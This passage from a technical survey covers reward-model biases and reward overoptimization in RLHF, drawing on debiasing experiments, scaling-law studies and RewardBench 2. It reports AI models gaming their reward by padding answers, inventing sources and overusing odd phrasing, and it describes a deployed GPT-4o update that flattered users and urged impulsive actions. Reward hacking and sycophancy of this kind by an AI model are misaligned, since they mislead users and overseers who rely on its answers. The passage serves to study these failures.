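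The base models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to these words before instruction training. To rule out differences in data and method, the researchers trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing.

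With another dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. The gap shrank as the data grew, but largely closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, produced a reward model that favored communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the other two at 106,000 comparisons. An existing pair of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training included a term meant to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and this term may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

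These experiments are strong evidence that the base model influences the score, since nothing else of substance differed between the retrained models, but weak evidence that the features refer to the wrong things. Nothing suggests that Llama misunderstands the word "love" or that Gemma misunderstands "freedom". Both models can represent the two concepts, but they seem to weight them differently. Comparisons between chatbot answers probably contain little information about which of the two is greater, so the score keeps whatever leaning the base model had. It isn't clear that either leaning is an error, because people also disagree about which is greater.

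The effect of more data fits this interpretation, because extra comparisons can correct a weight that earlier ones left poorly constrained. But a smaller gap shows only that the two reward models agree more, and both could still differ greatly from the raters. Agreement between a reward model and a policy of the same lineage would be even weaker evidence that either matches the raters.

### Biases that a change of weights can repair

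In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) estimated how much particular qualities of a text add to its score. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label 19 qualities in 160,800 pairs of dialogues that Anthropic had collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. They then fitted a weighted sum of these labels to the scores of a small open reward model, before and after it trained on this dataset.

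Other things being equal, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text before that training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. Training therefore moved the weights in the intended direction but left some bonus for eloquence, which the developers presumably did not want.

The trained reward model still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of pairs, including 8% that it had ranked correctly before training. Some of these disagreements probably come from doubtful human labels. Where the reward model was wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model was right both times. But the two models might also both misunderstand what the raters wanted. The 2.09-point bonus is for what GPT-4 Turbo labels as harmless, so this method can't establish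 whether the reward model's own features refer to harmlessness.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, went further by trying to remove biases from five reward models, four of them among the strongest available and one older model built on DeBERTa. For each bias, they collected answers that differed mainly in one quality, such as length. They averaged the final hidden states of the long answers and of the short ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction *p*, scaled to length 1. They then removed this direction from every hidden state before it reached the head:

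*h*′ = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

where α controls the strength of the correction and is normally 1. When the head is linear, this does exactly the same thing as leaving the hidden state alone and changing the head's weights:

*w* · *h*′ = (*w* − α(*w* · *p*)*p*) · *h*

In the earlier example with features for correct, flattering and long, removing the direction for length changes the weight on length from 0.5 to zero. The two answers' scores go from 1.6 and 1.4 to 1.5 and 1.0. Fein and colleagues checked whether a bias goes away when the features stay the same, so their experiment is close to a test for wrong weights.

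The correction largely worked for length. Using school mathematics problems, the researchers compared an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded to about 477 words. The DeBERTa model favored the padded answers. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length. The correction reduced both biases. On a broader benchmark, it cut the correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07.

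When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. All the corrections together lowered average accuracy on the broader benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this no significant loss, but their test allowed for a drop of up to five percentage points.

Overconfidence is the clearest example of a wrong weight on good features. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When a correct answer began with such a phrase, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, every model preferred the direct version on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version on questions where it didn't. The hidden states must already have contained information about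 which judgments were reliable, but the weight on sounding sure had masked it.

A related test shows that the same correction can also make a reward model worse. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, and checked whether the reward models favored high confidence more often on questions they could answer. For one Qwen-based model, the correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For a Llama-based model from the same developer, the full correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength correction left it unchanged. In the Llama-based model, the removed direction evidently carried useful information as well as the bias.

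The five models also favored answers in certain positions, such as the last option in a list. The correction significantly reduced this bias in three of them.

### Biases that resist

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models respond to the writing style of particular language models. They measured how typical an answer was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the answer's score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the styles of some language models. They argue that intervening on a single direction is unlikely to remove this bias, because style is entangled with content.

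It is hard to say what kind of error this is, or how much of it is an error. The test did not hold quality fixed, and a better language model will produce better answers in its own style, so a reward model that judged only quality could still show some correlation. To establish a bias, researchers would need to compare answers with the same content in different styles.

The evidence is better for sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. Here Fein and colleagues used only questions on which the reward model gave the right answer its highest score when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and measured how often the reward model favored it:

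| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |

Ideally, the figures would be 0% and 100%. The DeBERTa model's results can't be due to sycophancy alone. It answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion, but only 60% of them when the user supplied the right answer, so the extra text must have disturbed its scores in some other way. The AllenAI model's results are much more consistent with sycophancy, because it nearly always agreed with users who were right and more than half the time with users who were wrong.

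Whenever removing a direction for agreement reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other harm. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user lies along the same direction as useful signals in the hidden state.

This could still be a problem of weights. The network might have separate features for being correct and for agreeing with the user, with too much weight on agreement, and the researchers' direction might have mixed the two. Changing the weights differently would then work. Alternatively, the user's claim might alter the feature for correctness, so that it measures something like what is taken to be true in the conversation. The feature would then refer to the wrong thing whenever the user is mistaken, and changing its weight would affect good and bad agreement alike, as happened in the experiment.

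Lang and Forré's theory suggests how training could produce such a feature. A rater who shares a user's mistake will reward an answer that repeats it, believing the answer is correct. In those ratings, agreement with the user always coincides with believed correctness, so training a reward model to predict them does not teach it to separate the two. Sycophancy is therefore the best candidate for a wrong referent among the biases that Fein and colleagues measured. Researchers could test this by freezing the features and retraining the head on cases where the user is wrong and the rater knows the right answer. If sycophancy persisted on new questions, a wrong weight in the head could not be the whole explanation.

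## Reward overoptimization: how much of it is a pointers problem

A reward model that slightly overrates flattery does little harm while developers use it only to compare answers. When they train a policy against its score, the policy learns to flatter. Quality usually rises with the score at first, but past some point it falls while the score keeps rising. This is overoptimization. It looks like a case of the fourth premise, in which features fail to refer to what people meant. Researchers have measured overoptimization most carefully in experiments without human raters, which makes it possible to check how much of it is a pointers problem.

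### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring overoptimization with human raters is expensive because it requires accurate ratings at many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model, and defined its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* selection or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

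They measured how far the policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. With the starting model's average gold score set to zero, the gold score *R* closely followed one formula for best-of-*n*:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

and another for reinforcement learning:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score would rise without overoptimization, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces that gain.

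Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-*n*. The KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so each value of *d* corresponds to a number of answers to choose from:

| *d* | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at *d* = 5. With these constants, losing the whole gain would take an infeasible number of samples. RL has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. The RL formula peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

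Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and could withstand more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat guessing. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same ones four times made no difference.

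Two other results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their training settings.

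The RL formula also describes methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score and found that the formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the results but did not prevent overoptimization. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a utility function in a separate component.

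### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Their derivation treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the best of *m* answers typically scores about σ√(2 log *m*) above the average. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* answers and, in this model, gives no information about any others, so the data can't support a gain of much more than σ√(2 log 2*M*). A KL limit of *K* allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^*K* answers, which caps the gain at σ√(2*K*), and the lower of the two caps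 applies.

Developers should therefore raise the KL limit in proportion to log *M*. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which justifies doubling the limit but raises the cap on the gain by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used them to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score at any *n*. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, but one based on log *M* explained 99.0%. Curves based on √*M* and *M* explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. With realistic noise added, which changed about a third of the labels, √log *M* explained 95.1% and log *M* explained 95.4%. With clean labels, √log *M* fit significantly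 better than log *M* for the two larger proxies.

This is strong evidence that returns to preference data diminish steeply, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers increased *M* by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. They also didn't train any policies with RL; their alternative to best-of-*n* reweighted answers they had already sampled.

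The theory explains why the gold score stops rising, but not why it falls. Its ideal proxy gives each answer its expected gold score given the data. Optimizing such a proxy harder can't lower the gold score on average, because the proxy's estimates are right on average for whatever answers the policy produces. The gold score can fall only if the proxy systematically overrates the answers the policy moves toward.

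### Estimation error, shift and mistaken raters

A proxy can be wrong simply because it learned from too few comparisons. Gao and colleagues work out the consequences when the proxy score is the gold score *X* plus an independent error *Z*. If both follow bell curves centered on zero, then

E[*X* | proxy score = *s*] = *s* · Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

If the error has a quarter of the gold score's variance, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1.6. Selecting for high proxy scores also selects for errors that raise the score, so the policy's gold score rises by less than its proxy score. It still rises, however hard developers optimize. More data reduces the error and brings the two scores closer together.

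Since the gold score did fall in their experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had some other distribution or the fall had another cause. They think the main cause was that the optimized answers were unlike those the proxy was trained on.

A simple example shows why more data may not help with this. Suppose an answer of *x* hundred words has a true score of 6*x* − *x*², which is highest at 300 words, but the reward model can only give length a fixed weight. If the starting policy writes answers spread evenly between 0 and 200 words, the best-fitting weight is +4, which ranks every pair of those answers correctly. A policy trained on this score writes longer and longer answers. The true score rises until 300 words, then falls, reaching zero at 600. More comparisons of short answers would still give a weight of +4. Comparisons of answers between 200 and 400 words would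 give a weight of zero, so training would no longer favor longer answers.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes the general case. When no setting of a reward model's parameters fits the raters everywhere, the best setting depends on which answers developers want to score. Standard RLHF finds the best setting for the starting model's answers, then uses it to score the answers of a policy that changes during training, so it may not reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

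Their remedy is to retrain the reward model during RL on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy π is likely to write:

weight = π(*y*_c) π(*y*_r) / (π₀(*y*_c) π₀(*y*_r))

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write each of two answers, the pair gets nine times the weight. This weighting requires no new labels. In a summarization test with a 1-billion-parameter model and a gold reward model as the judge, it raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%.

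It is less clear that the weights produced this gain, because the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, so a pair that had become e^100 times less likely kept about 90% of its weight. The evidence is clearer in a toy problem with full-strength weights, where ordinary training improved the true reward and then made it worse, while three rounds with the correction came close to the best possible policy.

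Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for this shift inside the reward model. They passed each answer through a bottleneck, a compact set of numbers trained to keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. They then measured how far each answer lay from the starting model's answers in this space, giving more weight to directions in which those answers vary little. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that GPT-4 flagged as exploiting the reward were clear outliers, while the trained policies' other answers stayed close to the starting model's.

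The outliers fit the explanation based on shift, but they did not appear in the hidden states of a standard reward model, so developers can't rely on them as a warning when using one. Distance is also an imperfect sign of a bad answer, since an unusually good answer could be an outlier too. Penalizing distance during training helped only a little in one comparison. GPT-4 preferred answers from the policy trained with the penalty in 28.2% of cases and from the policy trained without it in 24.2%, and the rest were ties.

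Such a detector would probably also miss answers that exploit mistakes the raters made from the start, because similar answers would be common in the training data. As with the mistakes of the robot hand's raters, neither more data nor a more flexible reward model would correct them. The experiments by Gao and colleagues exclude such mistakes by design, because the gold model's labels are always right. They name this as the main limitation of their work.

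The three causes respond to different remedies:

| Cause | More comparisons of the starting model's answers | Comparisons of the current policy's answers | Better-informed raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Reduce it | Reduce it | Little effect |
| Shift under a misspecified model | Not a cure | Reduce it | Little effect |
| Mistaken raters | Not a cure | Not a cure | Reduce it |

For the middle column, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of length *d* into *k* rounds, each with fresh labels, would add β*d* log *k* to the gold score if every round followed the same law. They did not test this prediction.

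### Accurate reward models that train poor policies

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranks correctly. This can mislead, since the faulty model in the length example would score 100% on pairs from the starting policy.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the final policy. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For all 90 combinations, they measured policy regret, which is how far the gain in gold score from optimizing the proxy falls short of the gain from optimizing the gold model directly.

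More accurate proxies generally produced better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies of similar accuracy sometimes produced policies with very different regret. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only about 0.15 with PPO's results on them. How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the test pairs. For PPO, the best pairs compared top-ranked answers with middling ones, probably because PPO moves the policy toward the top of the range. For best-of-*n*, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better.

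Some regret comes from slow training rather than overoptimization. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy-gradient training also needs the scores to differ among the answers that the policy is likely to write. They show that as the variance of those scores shrinks, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3.

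Suppose a policy writes good answers half the time and fair ones half the time, and almost never writes gibberish. One reward model scores these answers 1, 0 and −1. Another scores them 1, 0.99 and −1. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the variance of the second model's scores for this policy is 10,000 times smaller, so the lower bound on training time is about 22 times higher. The second model would work well for a policy that often wrote gibberish, so the best reward model depends on the policy. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a proxy with more variance could train a better policy than the gold reward.

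A policy that performs poorly is weak evidence that the reward model's features refer to the wrong things, because the scores may be in the right order but too close together for the policy to learn from.

### Overoptimization without human concepts

In the gold-model experiments, the target is the output of a known network, so researchers can compute it for any text without asking what a person meant by "helpful" or whether helpfulness exists. Overoptimization still appears, so it can't be the same thing as the pointers problem if that problem is about capturing human concepts.

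The best reply is that the pointers problem doesn't require human concepts. Wentworth defines it as the problem of finding what corresponds to an agent's latent variables in the environment or in another system's model. The gold model computes its score from its own features, and a proxy up to 2,000 times smaller has to reproduce that score from different ones. On this reading, the experiment still contains the pointers problem, with a network in place of the person. Larger proxies withstood more optimization with the same data, which supports the reply because they can presumably represent more of what the gold model represents.

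The reply works for errors that occur because the proxy lacks a feature it needs. But Wentworth's problem concerns a utility that depends on things nobody observes, whereas the gold score depends only on the text, which the proxy receives in full. A proxy that matched the gold score on every text would therefore succeed completely, whatever features it used. With human ratings, a reward model could reproduce every one and we still would not know what the raters cared about.

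Overoptimization can also occur when the two models share all their features. Suppose the gold score is 2 × correct − 0.1 × length, where "correct" runs from 0 to 1 and length is in hundreds of words. A proxy trained on too little data gives length a weight of +0.1 instead. A policy trained on the proxy first learns to give correct answers, and the gold score rises toward 2. Then it can raise the proxy score only by writing more, and at 2,000 words the gold score is back to zero. Both features measure what they should throughout, and developers could fix the proxy by changing only the weight on length.

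The pointers problem can also occur when a gold-model experiment would show no overoptimization. If a reward model predicted the robot hand's raters perfectly, its score and their approval would rise together throughout training. If an experiment used their approval as the gold standard, training would appear completely successful even though the hand never grasped the ball.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, come closer to treating all these failures as one. They argue that people's objectives depend on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and that a reward model compresses these into a score that gives different behaviors the same number. A valid proof and a fabricated one may score equally, and a policy trained to raise the score will produce whichever is easier. This describes many failures well, but compression alone can't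 be the fault. In their own formulation, the true objective is also a single number computed from those features, so it also gives many different behaviors the same value. A score is wrong only if it ranks two behaviors differently than the true objective does, or treats them as equal when the true objective does not. A missing feature, a wrong weight or a mistaken rater can each cause this.

The gold-model experiments show that estimation error and shift are enough to cause overoptimization, but they can't measure how much mistaken raters or wrong concepts add in practice. Researchers could estimate this for tasks with checkable answers, such as finding planted bugs in code. They would train one reward model on judgments from hurried raters and another on the same number of judgments from raters who knew where the bugs were, then compare the policies trained against each.

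### The planner as an adversary

Best-of-*n* selection is a crude form of planning. Millidge warns that a planner acts as its reward model's adversary, but he is writing about much more powerful searches. He adds that it is often easier to find a strange plan the reward model overrates than a plan that solves the problem.

A planner also exploits errors in its world-model, which predicts where each plan will lead. A robot whose world-model wrongly predicts that it can pass through a glass door will favor routes through the door. This can happen even with a perfect utility function, so some of the damage from hard optimization has nothing to do with how anyone represents values.

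Millidge suggests that a planner exploiting its reward model's errors would act incoherently. This is partly reassuring, because the quality of the reward model would then limit how much optimization an agent could usefully apply. But a commenter objected that the agent could instead pursue a strange goal coherently, such as maximizing paperclips on camera. The commenter granted that some utility functions might vary so erratically that the agent's behavior would be incoherent.

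Whether overoptimization produces noise or consistent pursuit of something odd should depend on whether the reward model's errors are isolated or systematic. A planner that searches afresh before each decision can exploit an error that occurs only once, so its behavior might look random even though each choice had the highest score. RL favors errors that recur across many prompts, because a policy can turn those into habits. The known failures of trained policies look like habits. For example, Gao and colleagues mention policies that write very long answers when people would prefer short ones, and one of Raychev and colleagues' policies came to begin nearly every story with the same line. These failures suggest consistent pursuit of something odd more than noise, though the evidence is indirect because these policies don't plan far ahead.

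Millidge also proposes that an agent track its reward model's uncertainty. Far from the training data, a well-calibrated reward model would be so uncertain that the agent would have almost no preference between actions and little reason to pursue extreme plans. This requires the reward model to distinguish unfamiliar situations from familiar ones. Miao and colleagues' standard reward model showed no clear outliers, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

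### Goblins and flattery in ChatGPT

OpenAI has described two cases in which rewards shaped a deployed model in unintended ways. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the stranger one. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere.

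OpenAI then compared answers from RL training that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of creatures rose there, they rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit further, because it reused some of the model's own answers as examples. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. Training of GPT-5.5 had already started, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

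A goblin metaphor is playful, and OpenAI says that a single one could be charming. The problem was repetition across millions of conversations, which a reward that scores one answer at a time can't detect, however well its features match people's concepts. In the classification by Pan and colleagues, this is closer to an error of scope than to an ontological error. Part of the explanation may still be that the reward's feature for playfulness referred to goblins instead. The spread to other personalities is a different kind of failure. The Nerdy reward did not apply there, so the spread reflects how the policy generalized rather than what the reward measured.

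OpenAI does not say what computed the Nerdy reward. If it was a reward model trained on comparisons, the preference for creatures might have come from a chance pattern in those comparisons, which more data would correct. If it was an AI judge with a written description of the style, the preference would have come from how the judge applied a word such as "playful", and more human comparisons would have helped only if developers used them to retrain the judge.

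The other case had more serious effects. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and its changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. This sounds like a wrong weight, applied to whole reward signals instead of features. If the primary signal measured the right things, restoring its influence would solve the problem.

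But the ratings also measured something different from what OpenAI wanted. A user who is furious with a colleague may give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages an angry email, then regret sending it the next day. The rating records how the answer seemed at the time, not whether it helped. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would change what the signal measures as well as how much it counts, although long-term satisfaction is still only evidence of a user's welfare. The sycophancy case is therefore a better candidate for a pointers problem than the goblins are.

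OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its reward signals or turned users' ratings into a score. If a learned reward model predicted the ratings, it might have overestimated how much users liked agreement, and the policy might then have exploited that error. But if the ratings themselves favored sycophantic answers that strongly, a perfect model of them would have produced the same behavior.

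## When the policy and the reward model represent answers differently

Research on overoptimization mostly compares a reward model with the people or the gold model it learned from. But the policy is also a neural network with its own features, and nothing in RLHF makes these match the reward model's features. Wentworth's definition of the pointers problem covers this mismatch, but it is less clear how much harm it does.

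### Distinctions that only one network draws

If two answers differ in a way that changes the policy's hidden state but not the reward model's, the reward model gives them the same score, so the reward doesn't train the policy to favor either one.

Suppose a policy has a feature that distinguishes sources it remembers from sources it has made up, while the reward model detects only whether an answer cites a source and adds a point if it does. If the policy remembers a suitable source for 40% of questions, it can earn the point on those by citing what it remembers, but on the other 60% it can earn the point only by inventing a source. Training on this score will therefore produce invented sources, even though the score doesn't reward them more than real ones.

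Conversely, the reward model may distinguish the correct date of a historical event from a plausible wrong one when the policy can't. Suppose a correct date scores 1 point, a wrong date scores −1 and an answer with no date scores 0. If the policy's dates are right 30% of the time, including one scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points. The policy learns to leave dates out, even though a correct date would score higher. It might memorize the dates for its training prompts, but that won't help with new prompts.

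A mismatch between the policy's features and the reward model's matters only if it makes the scores wrong, or hard to learn from, on the answers the policy writes. The policy learns from the score alone, so two reward models that gave every answer the same score would train the same policy, even if their features differed. In the first example, the underlying fault is that the reward model lacks a feature people care about. If the policy lacked that feature too, there would be no mismatch, but the policy would still invent sources.

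### Reward models that select well but train poorly

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the pairing of policy and reward model matters. Most of the benchmark measures whether a reward model gives its highest score to the one good answer among four. Another part measures whether it gives similar scores to equally good answers. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a color of the rainbow, so the gap between their scores should be smaller than the gap between either score and that of a wrong answer.

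Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions by imitating examples. Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to choose better answers on seven other tests, with a correlation of 0.87.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The selection and PPO results below come from different sets of tests, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

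| Reward models | Number | Benchmark | Selection | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, same prompts as PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, but they were poor for training the policy. The one with the top benchmark score left the policy at 54.5, almost where it started. A Tulu-based reward model trained on the same comparisons with the same settings brought the policy to 60.4. Among the nine well-matched reward models, benchmark scores made little difference, and even the one that scored 49.8 produced a policy at 60.2.

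Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to a model of the policy's own lineage, instead of using the leading reward model itself. The advice rests on one policy and three mismatched reward models, so it may not hold generally. "Lineage" is also defined narrowly here, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages even though they descend from the same base model and differ only in later training. They probably share many features, which makes the size of the effect surprising.

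The two reward models trained on different prompts are easier to explain, because they were also worse at selection than eight of the nine well-matched ones. The Tulu comparisons include answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, so training only on another dataset probably gave these two less information about the kind of answer they had to score.

### What PPO needs that selection does not

In the selection test, all 16 answers came from the model that PPO later trained. The Llama-based reward models ranked those answers well, so failing to represent this policy's writing can't explain the poor PPO results, at least at the start of training. The cause must be something that PPO uses and selection doesn't.

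Razin and colleagues showed that policy-gradient training can be slow when the reward model gives the policy's likely answers similar scores. Best-of-*n* selection uses only the order of the scores, and they proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. A reward model that ranked Tulu's answers correctly with nearly equal scores would therefore work well for selection but train the policy slowly.

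Razin and colleagues tested the effect of spread on a handful of reward models, one of which ranked every pair correctly but had compressed scores. The spread of scores correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28 with that gain, partly because the set included the accurate model with compressed scores. The average of spread and accuracy correlated best with the gain, at 0.94. Malik and colleagues list each reward model's results on the benchmark, in selection and in PPO, but those results can't show whether the Llama-based models gave Tulu's answers a narrow spread.

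The scale of the scores could also matter. In the formula for the best policy under RLHF, the score appears only as *r*/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. Malik and colleagues note that score ranges can differ greatly between reward models. They tried the mismatched reward models with β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap in PPO results remained. But that change is equivalent to multiplying the scores by only about 1.5, so the test doesn't rule out a larger difference in scale.

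A third possibility is distribution shift. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence from the starting model of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, and every answer still comes from that model. PPO can move the policy much further. A reward model from the same lineage as the policy might stay accurate for longer as the answers change, but testing this would require measuring its accuracy on answers from later in training.

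The source of a reward model's training answers can affect its accuracy even when the starting model stays the same. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models from one starting model and varied the share of comparisons that used the policy's own answers. The reward model trained only on the policy's answers was 66.0% accurate on the policy's answers and 63.0% accurate on other models' answers. The one trained on none of the policy's answers was 58.7% and 76.2% accurate, respectively. A benchmark of other models' answers would rank the second reward model higher, although it was worse at judging the policy it had to train. Its rewards for the policy's answers also had half the variance, so the effects of reward variance and distribution shift are difficult to separate even in this experiment.

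PPO also has a critic, which developers sometimes initialize as a copy of the reward model, as Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) did in *It Takes Two*. If the reward model comes from a different lineage than the policy, so does the critic. The different features might make the critic's early forecasts poor, which could do harm even when the reward model's scores are good.

Good test results can fail to carry over to training for reasons other than lineage. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes two reward models of the same design, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. They predicted preferences about equally well, but training with the larger one produced much better policies.

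### "Seamlessness" in 2024

Lu and colleagues studied the fit between a policy and its reward model a year before *RewardBench 2*. They trained ten policies and ten reward models of varying quality from Llama 2 7B, using questions from Stack Exchange, and ran RLHF with each combination. Better policies and better reward models improved the results at first, but beyond a certain quality they made no further difference.

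To find out why, the researchers had two of the policies answer 1,000 questions and asked people which answer they preferred. The best reward model disagreed with them on about 40% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. (The paper's abstract puts the mismatch at 35%.) Larger reward models did no better, agreeing with people 60.5% of the time when built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 60.7% at 13 billion and 60.4% at 70 billion. Some of the pairs were probably close enough that people would also have disagreed with one another.

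Lu and colleagues then defined an automatic measure, which they call SEAM, for each prompt *x*:

SEAM(*x*) = Σ π(*y*_i | *x*) · ε(*y*_i)

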